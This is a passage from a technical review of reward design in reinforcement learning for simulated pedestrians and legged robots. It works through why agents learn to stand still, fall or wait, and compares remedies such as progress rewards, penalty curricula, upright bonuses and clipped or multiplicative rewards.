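The problem also arises outside pedestrian simulation. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) prove that it can occur in any task where an agent can reach a goal at a finite cost but could also follow a loop that avoids it. For any such task, some combination of positive step costs and discount factor makes it optimal never to reach the goal. Looping forever has an infinite total cost without discounting, but discounting makes that total finite, so it can be less than the cost of reaching the goal.

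Their example has six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. The agent can step left or right, and the penalty for each step is one more than the number of its current position. Going from 0 to the goal adds up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 before discounting. If the agent keeps stepping left at position 0, it stays there and receives a penalty of 1 each time, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). With both totals discounted, staying put has the lower penalty whenever γ is below about 0.916.

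The proof shows that bad combinations exist but doesn't show that they are common. But the pedestrian calculations use a realistic energy formula and an ordinary discount factor, so designers can evidently end up with a bad combination without choosing unusual settings.

One alternative is to maximise the average reward per step, which Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) recommend in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* for tasks that continue without end. This change alone would not get the pedestrians moving. Suppose a pedestrian returns to the start after each arrival and walks the 10 metres again. The penalty is 4.46 per second for walking and 2.23 for standing, so each arrival would need a bonus of at least 16.8 to make up the difference. Georgiev and colleagues analyse this kind of repeated task and find that the bonus has to fall within a certain range.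 If it is too small, the robot may score higher by repeating a low-penalty loop that never reaches the goal. Changing the bonus can also make a different route to the goal optimal.

### How large a payment for progress has to be

The remedy in the 2023 paper is a guiding potential, an extra reward that draws the agent towards its goal. A simple version pays the agent for its speed towards the goal. If c is the payment per metre of progress, an agent walking straight to its goal receives

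c v − e_s − e_w v²

per second, and a standing agent still receives −e_s. At the best walking speed the energy charge is 2e_s, so walking gives a higher reward than standing when c v* is more than e_s, that is, when

c > √(e_s e_w) ≈ 1.68

Above this value, a pedestrian walking at 1.33 m/s receives a higher reward than a standing one in every second of the walk, and it receives no penalty after arriving. Its return is therefore higher whatever the discount factor or time limit. This removes both causes of the global do-nothing optimum.

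However, the minimum payment doesn't make 1.33 m/s the best speed. An agent that cares only about its immediate reward will choose c/(2e_w), which at the minimum payment is about 0.67 m/s. Doubling the payment to c = 2√(e_s e_w) ≈ 3.35 solves this, because the reward per second then becomes a perfect square with a minus sign:

−(√e_s − √e_w v)²

The reward is zero at 1.33 m/s and negative at every other speed, so walking straight to the goal at 1.33 m/s scores zero in total and any other constant speed scores less. The best speed therefore no longer depends on γ. Raising c further would make a heavily discounting agent walk faster. At c = 5.04, for example, it would prefer 2 m/s.

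Rewarding progress towards the goal should also help agents early in training, because even a small first step in the right direction scores better than standing. Wandering still uses energy for no net reward, because the reward for moving closer and the penalty for moving away cancel out.

This reward for progress resembles the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, which leaves the best policy unchanged. With discounting, however, the progress reward can change the best policy, because it gives a standing agent nothing. If the potential is −c times the distance to the goal, potential-based shaping gives an agent c(1 − γ) times that distance for every step it stands still. At 10 metres and c = 3.35, that is 0.335 per step, which is more than the 0.223 penalty for standing. Over an endless episode, a standing agent would collect the same total discounted bonus as a walking one,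 so standing would remain the best policy wherever it was before.

A designer could also penalise agents that have not arrived when time runs out. This lowers the return from standing still, but discounting weakens the effect. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 200 steps away counts for about 13% of its full value at the start of the episode. In the ten-metre example, the penalty would have to be about 32, nearly as large as the total energy penalty for the walk, before walking at 1.33 m/s scored better than standing. A fixed penalty also gives an untrained agent little guidance, because it is the same for every failed attempt, wherever the agent ends up.

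Kwiatkowski and colleagues evaluated reward functions in a range of crowd scenarios and scored them by energy efficiency. They found that minimising energy directly is viable if the designer pairs it with a guiding potential of the right size. However, energy scores should be reported with success rates, because the motionless crowd scored so well in 2022.

### What a curriculum can fix

A curriculum could first teach agents to walk with an easier reward, such as one for progress, and then switch to a reward based on energy alone. That would address the problem beginners face, because the agents would already know how to reach the goal. Whether they kept walking after the switch would depend on the energy reward.

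The table for the ten-metre walk gives a rough estimate of the barrier between walking and standing. Without discounting, the energy penalty rises to as much as 50.9 as an agent gradually slows from 1.33 m/s, then drops to 44.6 when it stands still. This barrier should keep a trained walker walking. At γ = 0.99, the penalty falls as the agent slows to 0.73 m/s, then rises by only about 0.3 before falling again towards standing. Ordinary exploration noise could carry an agent over a barrier that small, so a curriculum that ends with only the discounted energy penalty would probably not keep the crowd moving. The designer would have to keep the progress reward in the final stage or raise γ.

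The time limit matters even at γ = 1, because other pedestrians force detours. Standing for 20 seconds incurs a penalty of 44.6, the same as walking about 13.3 metres at the best speed. If crowding lengthened the ten-metre route by more than a third, doing nothing would again be the global optimum. A trained walker might keep walking, but only because it was at a local optimum, and a more thorough optimiser could find that standing scores better.

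## Legged robots that stand still until penalties are phased in

The simulated pedestrians had only an energy penalty, but a legged robot in training often has ten or more penalties. Standing still keeps nearly all of them low. Designers often avoid this problem with a schedule that phases the penalties in during training.

### What a walking reward pays for

Most of these robots learn in simulation before running on real machines. At each step the controller receives the state of the robot's joints and body and a commanded velocity, and it outputs a target angle for each joint (a four-legged robot typically has 12). The targets are usually offsets from a standing pose, so an output of zero means standing. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, point out that such a controller starts out standing, whereas one that outputs torques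 mostly falls over at first. Starting from standing avoids many useless falls, but it also starts training very close to a policy of doing nothing.

A typical reward for each step has this form:

reward = w × exp(−(velocity error)²/σ²) − w₁(torque)² − w₂(joint speed)² − w₃(joint acceleration)² − w₄(foot slip)² − w₅(body contacts)

The first term, the task reward, is largest when the robot moves exactly as commanded, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks as the error grows. In *Bridging the Gap* (2026), the version for three of Unitree's four-legged robots has w = 1.5 and σ = 0.5 m/s. A second term of the same shape adds at most 0.75 for turning at the commanded rate. The penalties include 2.0 times the squared vertical speed of the body and 0.0002 times the squared torque.

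A robot that stands in its usual pose has no joint speed, no joint acceleration, no slipping feet and no body contacts. It still needs some torque to hold itself up, but so does a walking robot. It also collects part of the task reward. The table shows how much it collects when commanded to walk straight ahead, calculated for this report from the weights above.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Tracking reward when standing | Most that walking can add | Added by the first 0.1 m/s |
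|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 1.17 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.03 | 1.47 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | under 0.001 | 1.50 | under 0.001 |

When the commanded speed is low, walking earns little more reward than standing. At a command of 0.25 m/s, a perfect walk earns only 0.33 more, and a body that moves up or down at 0.4 m/s loses 0.32 of that to the penalty on vertical speed alone. If all the commands were this slow, standing could easily be the global optimum.

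With a fast command, walking brings much more reward, but the first small movements bring almost none. At 1.5 m/s, the tracking reward behaves like the narrow bell curve in Vastola and colleagues' model, and standing still is a local optimum far from the reward's peak.

A wider bell makes the first steps towards a fast command worth more, but it also gives more reward for standing. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a width of 1 and combines the forward, sideways and turning errors in one exponent. Averaged over the paper's full range of commands, a motionless robot earns about 32% of the maximum tracking reward. Training starts with much slower commands, and when they are at a quarter of their full range, a motionless robot earns about 92%. (Both percentages are original calculations.)

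### The schedule of Hwangbo and colleagues

Hwangbo and colleagues trained controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. When penalties on torque and joint speed are low, simulated robots tend to move unnaturally, in ways that might not work on hardware. High penalties make them stand still because, the researchers explain, standing is then already a good local minimum of the cost.

Their remedy is a curriculum factor, k_c, that multiplies the penalties. It starts at k₀ = 0.3, and after each training iteration

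new k_c = (old k_c)^k_d, with k_d = 0.997

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power slightly below 1 makes it slightly larger, so the factor climbs towards 1 without ever quite reaching it. After j iterations it equals

k_c = k₀^(0.997^j)

In the walking task, k_c scales the penalties for torque, joint speed, foot slip, body tilt, abrupt changes in torque and failing to lift the feet high enough. It also scales the random disturbances. The terms for matching the commanded velocity and turning rate keep their full weight throughout.

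The table gives the factor at several points in training. The last column uses the lower starting value from a later project by Kumar, Fu and colleagues, discussed below.

| Iteration | k_c from 0.3 | k_c from 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 750 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 1,500 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
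| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Hwangbo and colleagues write that k₀ "should be chosen to prevent the initial tendency to stand still". They add that a designer can tune it by watching the first hundred iterations. The factor rises only from 0.30 to 0.41 over those iterations, so a robot that hasn't started moving by then probably needs a lower k₀.

They chose k_d so that the factor would reach about 0.9 or more by the end of training. At these settings, it reaches 0.9 after about 810 iterations. They suspect many other rules that rise steadily towards 1 would work about as well.

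The starting value determines how clumsy a beginner can be and still gain by moving. Moving scores better than standing when

k_c × extra penalties at full weight < extra tracking reward

When the penalties are scaled by k_c = 0.3, moving still increases the total reward as long as its full-weight penalties are less than about 3.3 times the tracking reward it adds. At k_c = 0.03, the limit is about 33 times the tracking reward.

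The trained controller followed commands more accurately than the best earlier controller for ANYmal and used less torque. A second controller, trained for speed, reached 1.5 m/s on the real robot, 25% above the robot's previous record. Hwangbo and colleagues did not report a comparison between the penalty schedule and training at full penalties from the start, so these results don't show how much the schedule contributed.

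### A lower start and a straight line

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) had the same problem in *RMA* with the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot from Unitree. They mainly wanted a controller that adapts to a new load or surface within a fraction of a second. One term of the reward is 20 times the forward speed, with the speed capped at 0.35 m/s, and the other nine terms are penalties. Eight of the penalties, including those on joint speed, ground impact and the size of the action, are phased in on a schedule.

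When the penalties started at full weight, the robot learned to stay in place according to the paper's main text, but learned to fall according to the supplement. Both outcomes make sense under this reward. A standing robot earns nothing for forward speed, and a fall ends both the episode and the penalties.

Even a robot that is trying to stand incurs some penalty, because training keeps the standard deviation of the exploration noise above 0.2. With 12 joints and a weight of 0.07 on the squared action, the noise alone would reduce the reward by about 0.03 per step. This may be enough to make falling slightly better than standing in some runs.

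Kumar and colleagues used the same update rule as Hwangbo and colleagues, but with a lower starting value, k₀ = 0.03. Each new value depends only on the last one, so the lower start only adds about 356 iterations to the beginning of the schedule. The factor passes 0.99 after about 1,950 of the 15,000 training iterations, so the robot trained at almost full penalties for most of the run and still learned to walk well.

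This suggests that standing was a local optimum in this case. In simulation tests, the trained controller received an average of 5.22 per step for forward motion, after deductions for sideways movement and turning. If the paper's averages for ground impact and abrupt torque changes are in the same units as the reward, those two penalties would reduce this by only about 0.2 in total. The paper doesn't give averages for all the other penalties, but they would have to be very large for standing to score better.

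The Solo12 robot's designers used a simpler ramp after finding that their robot could learn to stand still. Their reward is

total reward = tracking reward − k_c × penalties

and k_c rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. A second factor increases the sensor noise, the random variation in the motor controllers and the range of commanded speeds. It rises more slowly, because the designers found that separating the two worked better.

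With this order, the penalties may reach full weight while the commands are still fairly slow, when walking adds the least reward over standing still. This is probably less harmful to a robot that has already learned to move than to one that is still learning to.

### A robot that started walking without a ramp

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained the same A1 robot in the same simulator for *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, which describes no schedule for phasing in penalties. The robot first learned to stand still, around epoch 500 of 15,000, but then started to move forward, using slightly more energy.

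For a target speed v*, the reward for each step is

−20|v − v*| − (sideways speed)² − (turning rate)² − 0.04 × power + 20v*

The last term is a bonus for staying upright, and power is the sum over the motors of torque times joint speed. A motionless robot loses 20v* for missing the target speed and gains 20v* from the bonus, so it scores about zero. At any forward speed v up to the target, these two terms add up to 20v, so the robot earns more with every small increase in speed, starting from rest.

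The energy penalty is also small compared with this reward. Moving scores better than standing whenever

0.04 × power < 20 × speed

which means whenever the robot uses less than 500 joules per metre, assuming standard units. The trained robot used about 31 per metre when walking, 41 when trotting and 91 when bouncing at high speed. A beginner could therefore use 16 times as much energy per metre as the trained walker and still do better than by standing.

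A steady reward for speed can't be the whole explanation, because Kumar and colleagues also rewarded speed at 20 per m/s from rest, and their robot stayed in place or fell. The two projects had the same discount factor and the same minimum exploration noise. The clearest difference is in the penalties. Fu and colleagues penalised energy use, sideways movement and turning, while Kumar and colleagues penalised many more quantities, several of which rise whenever an untrained robot moves its legs. The comparison isn't controlled, because the projects also differed in other ways, such as how much they varied the robot's load and the ground's friction.

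The terrain seems less likely to be the reason. Fu and colleagues trained on slightly uneven ground, but when they tried flat ground instead, the robot still moved in all ten runs, though with unnatural, unstable gaits. Kumar and colleagues' robot stood still even though it also trained on uneven ground. The uneven ground probably did more to improve the robot's gait than to get it moving.

Fu and colleagues also trained robots without the energy penalty. These robots tapped their feet rapidly, which wasted energy and would not have worked on real hardware. A penalty weight of 0.04 prevented this without making the robots stand still.

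The shape of the tracking reward still causes problems in recent work. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) trains a robot to cross difficult terrain and reports that the robot stays timid and never crosses with an exponential tracking reward alone. The paper notes that designers often add a reward for reaching a position on the far side. This robot cannot measure how far it has travelled, so the paper instead adds a bonus whenever the forward speed is within a band around the commanded speed. If the band excludes zero, a standing robot gets no bonus.

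### Waiting until the last moment

A position reward can create a different kind of idleness. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, gave ANYmal a target between 1 and 5 metres away and six seconds to get there. The task reward is zero for the first five seconds. During the last second it is

1/(1 + distance²)

where distance is how far the robot is from the target in metres. The robot can choose its own route, speed and gait as long as it arrives in time.

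A motionless robot earns half of the maximum reward if the target is 1 metre away and about 4% if it is 5 metres away. Averaged over the range of distances, it earns about 15%. This reward arrives so late that it gives an untrained robot little guidance. Rudin and colleagues therefore add a temporary reward for moving towards the target, equal to the cosine of the angle between the robot's velocity and the direction of the target. The robot's speed doesn't affect this temporary reward, so even very slow movement straight towards the target earns the full amount.

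This extra reward disappears once the task reward reaches half of its maximum. The schedule is performance-based, but it applies to a bonus instead of a penalty. Because the bonus is gone by the end of training, it can't cause slow progress to earn more reward than arriving in the final reward function.

The robot could then reach the target, but discounting favored leaving late. Penalties for walking count less the later they come, while the end-of-episode reward is the same whenever the robot leaves, as long as it arrives in time. Rudin and colleagues explain that the robot therefore learns to wait and then run to the target at the last moment.

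For example, at 50 steps a second and γ = 0.99, a robot that waits three seconds before starting the same walk reduces its discounted penalties by 78%. Unlike the pedestrians earlier in the report, who never left under strong discounting, this robot does complete its task, but it stands still for part of the episode.

To prevent this, Rudin and colleagues penalise the robot at every step when it is moving slower than 0.1 m/s and is more than 0.5 metres from the target. They describe the penalty as small. A simple calculation shows roughly how large it has to be. Suppose walking adds a penalty of p per step, the walk takes L steps, and each step of waiting has a penalty of q. Leaving now is better than waiting one more step if

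q > p × (1 − γ^L)

The right-hand side is always less than p, so a waiting penalty equal to the extra penalty for walking is always enough. For a two-second walk at the settings above, 63% of that extra penalty is enough.

A robot can avoid the penalty by pacing in a circle at just over 0.1 m/s. It would gain little by doing so, because pacing incurs movement penalties and brings the robot no closer to its target. Li and Shi's advice against penalising a lack of progress doesn't apply here, because doing nothing triggers the penalty.

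Rudin and colleagues compared their full method with a velocity-tracking reward that used the same penalty weights. With a success rate of at least 95%, their method could cross gaps of up to 1.2 metres and stairs with steps of up to 0.4 metres, while the velocity-tracking controller managed only 0.15 and 0.22 metres. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but they did not test the waiting penalty separately. They also found that training was less stable, and changing the random seed could make a run fail.

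They argue that the penalties don't compete with the task reward in this set-up, because the robot can reduce them freely as long as it arrives. This holds only while the penalties are moderate. For a target 5 metres away, arriving adds at most 96% of the maximum task reward. If the penalties for the walk exceeded that, the robot would do better to stay where it was.

### Ramps that depend on performance

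Hwangbo, Kumar and the Solo12 team raise the penalties on a fixed schedule, whether or not the robot has learned anything. Some recent projects instead adjust the penalties according to how well the robot is doing.

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) trains a separate controller for each of about 1,000 simulated robots with two, four or six legs. Because tuning a penalty schedule by hand for each robot would be impractical, a coefficient between 0 and 1 scales all 16 penalties, along with the random variation in the physics. The coefficient rises by 0.01 after an episode in which the robot did not fall and its average velocity error was below 0.4 m/s, and drops by 0.01 after any other episode. Reaching the full penalties therefore takes at least 100 successful episodes.

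This rule can get a robot that has stopped moving to start again. A motionless robot passes the test only if the commanded speed is below 0.4 m/s. If commands ranged evenly from −1 to 1 m/s both forwards and sideways, with one command per episode, it would pass in about one episode in eight. The coefficient would soon fall to zero, and the robot could practise moving without penalty again. But if all the commands were slow, the robot could pass by standing still, and the penalties would rise to full strength anyway.

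Because the steps up and down are the same size, the coefficient stops rising when the robot passes the test in only half of its episodes. A robot that does poorly at the task may therefore never train on the full penalties. The rule can also hide a badly weighted reward. If standing still became the global optimum at, say, 70% of the full weights, the robot would start to fail the test there and the coefficient would drop. The designer would get a robot that walks, but it would have trained with weaker penalties than the reward specifies, so the coefficient's final value is worth checking.

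*GeCCo* (2025) uses a test that is harder to pass by standing still. Its robots have to complete a series of stages, each requiring particular foot contacts. The penalty scale starts at zero and rises with the curriculum level. A robot moves up a level if it completes at least 10 stages in an episode, and down if it completes fewer than 5. If it completes 5 to 9, it stays at the same level, which gives it time to adjust to the current penalties. A further penalty on fast foot movements applies only after a certain level.

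| Project | Starting scale | What raises the penalties | Can they fall again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwangbo and colleagues | 0.3 | Each training iteration | No |
| Kumar and colleagues | 0.03 | Each training iteration | No |
| *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* | 0 | Training time, in a straight line | No |
| *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* | 0 | Episodes with no fall and a small velocity error | Yes |
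| *GeCCo* | 0 | Episodes with at least 10 completed stages | Yes |

Rewards with many penalties are still in use. *Shape Your Body* (2026) uses 19 penalty terms, two rewards for staying upright and a curriculum coefficient between 0 and 1. Some designers also stop the total reward from going below zero. *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) does this to keep large penalties from destabilising training.

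### Whether the ramp itself helps

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* justifies using a ramp on the practical grounds that it makes training less sensitive to the exact penalty weights. Kumar and colleagues argue that without a small starting multiplier, the robot has only negative experiences early on and can't learn to walk quickly. They support this with a plot of the reward and penalties over training, but it doesn't include a run without the multiplier.

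The Solo12 project ran the most direct test on a legged robot, using three random seeds for each set-up. When the penalties and terrain difficulty both increased gradually, the robot reached the highest average reward, tracked its commands best and varied little between runs. Without a curriculum, it learned more slowly, varied more between runs and ended with a lower reward. Its penalties stayed low but it followed the commanded velocity poorly, as one would expect from a robot that hardly moves.

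Another set-up had no penalties, and the robot learned to track its commands fully. The task was evidently learnable, so the penalties probably held the other robots back.

It isn't clear whether the runs without a curriculum also started on rough terrain. If they did, the terrain could explain some or all of the difference, because a third group of runs kept the penalty ramp but started on rough terrain, and those robots also had low penalties and poor tracking. Three seeds are also too few to estimate how often a robot would get stuck.

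*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* also varied the weight on power use. Raising the weight from 0 to 20 cut average power from 17.7 to 5.5 watts and increased the velocity error from about 0.08 to 0.28 m/s. The paper describes training as failing above a weight of 10, but even at 20 the robot still moved at close to the commanded speed of 1.5 m/s. A motionless robot would have had an error of 1.5 m/s. Repeating these runs without the ramp would show whether the ramp kept the robot moving at high weights.

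Freitag and colleagues' experiments with robot arms are stronger evidence that the order of training matters, and a legged robot could plausibly benefit in the same way. But Fu and colleagues' robot learned to walk without having its penalties phased in, so a designer whose robot stands still could also try removing some penalties. One well-chosen energy penalty may be enough, since Fu and colleagues found that torque, foot slip and joint speed all fell during training even though their reward didn't penalise any of them directly.

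## Simulated walkers with upright bonuses, early termination and clipped rewards

In one account of Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the robot learned to fall when trained with full penalties. This can happen under early termination, which ends an episode as soon as the walker falls. Designers use it because a walker learns little about walking while lying on the ground. But if every step brings a negative reward, the best policy is to fall as fast as possible.

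The usual remedy is an upright bonus, a fixed reward for every step in which the walker has not fallen. The table gives an invented example with episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

| Policy | Steps in the episode | Reward per step before bonus | Return without bonus | Return with a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse at once | 20 | −0.1 | −2 | +18 |
| Stand still | 1,000 | −0.1 | −100 | +900 |
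| Beginner's walk | 100 | −0.5 | −50 | +50 |
| Skilled walk | 1,000 | +1.5 | +1,500 | +2,500 |

Without the bonus, collapsing scores higher than everything except skilled walking, so a beginner learns to collapse. With the bonus, a standing walker collects 1,000 points for staying up and loses only 100 for the effort, so the beginner learns to stand still instead. If even skilled walking lost 0.2 per step, the global optimum would be collapsing without the bonus and standing still with it.

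The bonus matters only because falls shorten episodes. If every episode lasted 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 per step would add 1,000 points to every policy's score and wouldn't change which policy scored best. With early termination, an agent that falls loses the bonus for all the remaining steps. Suppose a learner has found the skilled gait but still falls after a while. Without the bonus, it scores better than an agent that stands still, even if it falls after one step. With a bonus of 1, it has to stay up for 360 steps to match standing still, and with a bonus of 5, it has to stay up for 754.

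A bonus of 0.2 would be enough to make standing better than collapsing, and the learner would then need only 59 steps. A designer should therefore probably choose a bonus just large enough to outweigh the penalties for standing. Fu and colleagues' bonus was close to that minimum, since it cancelled the penalty a motionless robot received for missing its target speed.

### Standing still for 5,000 points

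The walkers in the physics simulator MuJoCo are standard tests for learning algorithms. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained them with a simple method. The controller multiplies the walker's state by a table of numbers, which all start at zero. The algorithm changes the numbers in random directions, runs an episode for each change and its opposite, and moves the numbers towards the changes that scored better.

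Four of the six walkers used have an upright bonus. The largest bonus mentioned is the Humanoid's, at 5 points per step. A Humanoid that stands for 1,000 steps collects 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the actions that keep it upright. It can score a little more by falling forward at the end.

The search found policies that stood still for the full 1,000 steps, which Mania and colleagues describe as likely local optima. They explain that the bonus discourages policies that fall early, which a walker has to try before it can discover walking. They suspect the tasks include the bonus to help agents with random actions, which move constantly anyway, whereas their own controllers were deterministic.

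The lack of discounting may be another reason the bonus affected this method so strongly. The search compares undiscounted total rewards, so a fall at step 100 loses 900 full bonuses. In the example above, with a bonus of 5, the learner needed 754 steps to match the total reward for standing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it would need only 140, because most of the bonuses lost in a fall are far in the future and would count for little.

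Mania and colleagues removed the effect by subtracting the bonus during training and keeping the standard reward for evaluation. Policies that never fall all lose the same 5,000 points, so their ranking among themselves stays the same. The subtraction changes only how they compare with policies that fall. Removing the bonus could have brought back the incentive to collapse, but these tasks also reward forward speed, so even a forward fall gets some reward and a longer lunge gets more.

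The best Humanoid controllers then averaged over 11,500 points under the standard reward, the highest score in the literature at the time. At most 5,000 of those points came from the bonus. Across 100 random seeds, some Humanoids still settled into other local optima, such as hopping on one leg or walking backwards. The paper reports the standing policies but gives no scores for matched runs that kept the bonus, so it doesn't show how often the bonus caused agents to stand still.

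The bonus also distorts measures of success. Earlier papers had counted the Humanoid task as learned at 2,500 or 5,280 points. A walker can pass the first threshold by standing for a little over 500 steps and then falling, and the second is only 280 points more than it would earn by standing for the whole episode. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000, which their method took about 142,600 episodes to reach, roughly as many as an earlier gradient-based method.

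### A contest that paid 8.44 points for standing

Kidziński, Ong and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics*, describe a 2018 contest in which 425 teams trained a simulated person with a prosthetic leg. The controller set the activity of 19 muscles, and the model had to match a commanded velocity. An episode lasted up to 1,000 steps and ended early if the pelvis dropped below 0.6 metres. In the final round, the reward per step was

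10 − (forward speed error)² − (sideways speed error)² − 0.001 × (sum of squared muscle activations)

The 10 works as an upright bonus. The first command was 1.25 m/s straight ahead, so a motionless model lost 1.25² ≈ 1.56 points per step and kept 8.44. If the command never changed, standing for the full episode would score about 8,440 out of a possible 10,000. Walking could add at most 1.56 points per step, while falling gave up the 8.44 points that standing would have earned on each remaining step. Without discounting, a model that followed the command perfectly would have to stay up for 844 steps to score as much as one that stood still.

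In the first round, the reward was 9 minus the squared error from a target speed of 3 m/s, so standing still earned zero. The final round lowered the target speed and slightly raised the constant, which increased the return for standing still from 0 to more than 8,000.

Mattias Ljungström, who finished fourth, reports that the original reward produced agents "satisfied with standing still". He multiplied the velocity penalty by 8 and capped it at 12. When the commanded speed is 1.25 m/s, the multiplied penalty for standing still is 12.5, which the cap reduces to 12, so the agent scores 10 − 12 = −2 per step. Walking at the commanded speed still earns 10.

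Giving standing still a negative reward brings back the incentive to fall. An agent that could not move would do better to collapse than to stand for 1,000 steps at −2 per step. But by this formula the reward becomes positive once the model moves forward at about 0.13 m/s, so the agent doesn't have to learn much before staying up is worthwhile. Ljungström also added penalties for faults such as straight knees and crossed legs, which would raise that threshold for a clumsy walker. His final score was 9,939, but he changed several other parts of the training too, so we can't tell from the score how much the new velocity penalty contributed.

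Other entrants dealt with the same problem by changing the reward. Aditya Bhatt, who finished eighth, noted that the original reward encourages the agent to stay in one spot, and replaced it with 10/(1 + squared error). Jeremy Watson's agent tended to stand still to collect the reward for prolonging the episode, so he cut the constant from 10 to 2. The third-place team subtracted 8 from the reward and divided the result by 10, because rewards that were always positive had slowed learning. Apart from the scale, this is the same change as Watson's. The sixth-place team started with a reward of 1 − (squared error)/(squared target speed), which gives zero for standing.

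The table compares these rewards at a commanded speed of 1.25 m/s. The figures are original calculations that leave out muscle effort, discounting and the entrants' extra penalties.

| Reward | Standing, per step | Perfect walking, per step | Steps a perfect walker must last to match standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, final round | 8.44 | 10 | 844 |
| Bhatt | 3.90 | 10 | 390 |
| Watson | 0.44 | 2 | 219 |
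| Third-place team | 0.044 | 0.2 | 219 |
| Sixth-place team, first stage | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ljungström | −2 | 10 | 1 |

Watson intended the reward for standing to be negative, but by this formula it is negative only at commands above about 1.41 m/s. His change still cut the required survival time by about three quarters. Discounting shortens all these times. At Bhatt's discount factor of 0.98, the original reward requires 92 steps and the replacement requires 25.

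An intermediate version of the sixth-place team's walker, with better input features but the original reward, fell in 36% of test episodes and averaged about 8,355 points, roughly the score for standing still throughout. When the team also changed the reward, the fall rate dropped to 21% and the average score rose to about 9,098.

Lance Rane, who finished seventh, got his agents moving by starting each episode at a random point in a recorded human stride. He also rewarded them for imitating the recording. Agents trained without the mid-stride starts scored fairly well, mostly by staying still. An agent that starts mid-stride is already moving, so it can receive the reward for walking without first finding a way out of a stable stance. Rane later removed the imitation reward and trained on the velocity goal alone.

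### Clipping the total at zero

Designers can also remove the incentive to fall by making sure that no step has a negative total. *Shape Your Body*, the 2026 project that trains policies across many robot designs, uses

reward = max(tracking + c × (0.05 − penalties), 0) + c × 0.05

where c is the curriculum coefficient, which starts at 0. The two 0.05 terms are upright bonuses, one inside the clip and one outside. While c is 0, the total is just the tracking reward, so there is nothing to clip.

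When the penalties later outweigh the tracking reward, the clipped first part is zero and the robot receives only c × 0.05. A slightly better step then scores the same as a slightly worse one, so the robot gets no signal from small improvements. The bonus outside the clip still gives it a reason to stay up, as long as a fall ends the episode. But this project lowers the height below which an episode ends as c rises, until the limit reaches zero at c = 1. A collapsed robot then keeps collecting the bonus, so it has no reason to stand while the clipped part is zero.

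Exploration noise can still move a robot out of the flat region, because clipping negative totals to zero removes the penalties for failed attempts. Suppose a risky movement earns +1 one time in ten and −5 otherwise. Its average reward is −4.4 without clipping but +0.1 with it. This helps early in training, though it could also favor erratic movement over a steady gait.

Even with clipping, a robot still earns reward for standing still. When the commanded speed is low, a motionless robot's total reward stays well above zero, while a clumsy walker's may be clipped to zero. The gradual increase in c probably does more than clipping to get these robots walking.

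Plozza, Apostol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing*, use a milder version of clipping. To keep penalties from dominating, they multiply negative totals by 0.25 and leave positive totals alone. Among negative totals, less clumsy movement still scores higher, but by a quarter of the usual difference. A robot that received only negative totals would still gain by ending the episode. Their robot learned to climb real steps. The ablations they describe vary the noise, the state estimator and the robot's memory of past observations, so they don't test the reward scaling.

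### Multiplying by a factor that shrinks

Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, trained a four-legged robot to walk with many different gaits. They were concerned that the robot might abandon its task or end the episode early if penalties overwhelmed the task reward. They therefore multiply instead of adding:

reward = T × exp(−cP)

where T is the task reward, P is the total penalty and c is 0.02. They took this form from Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, who used c = 0.2. Since T is positive, every step is worth something and a fall always loses future reward. Ji and colleagues also subtract 10 points when any part of the robot other than its knees or feet touches the ground.

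Each extra unit of task reward T raises the total reward by exp(−cP), which is always positive, so the robot gains from progress at any level of penalty. Each extra unit of penalty P cuts the total by a fixed percentage, about 18% at c = 0.2. When T is close to zero, this cut is tiny, so the penalties matter only once the robot earns some task reward.

A very large P also weakens the signal for progress. At c = 0.2, a penalty of 10 leaves 14% of the signal and a penalty of 30 leaves about 0.2%. The reward is then nearly flat, as it is after clipping, but better steps still get higher rewards than worse ones.

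The next table applies the four rules to some invented steps, with c = 0.2 for the product.

| Step | Task reward | Penalty | Plain sum | Clipped at zero | Negative totals × 0.25 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Stumbling the wrong way | 0 | 3 | −3.00 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Clumsy walking | 0.6 | 3 | −2.40 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.33 |
| Less clumsy walking | 0.6 | 2 | −1.40 | 0 | −0.35 | 0.40 |
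| Skilled walking | 2 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.81 |

Only the clipped reward gives the two clumsy walks the same score. But standing scores higher than both under every rule, so none of these rules is enough to get this beginner walking.

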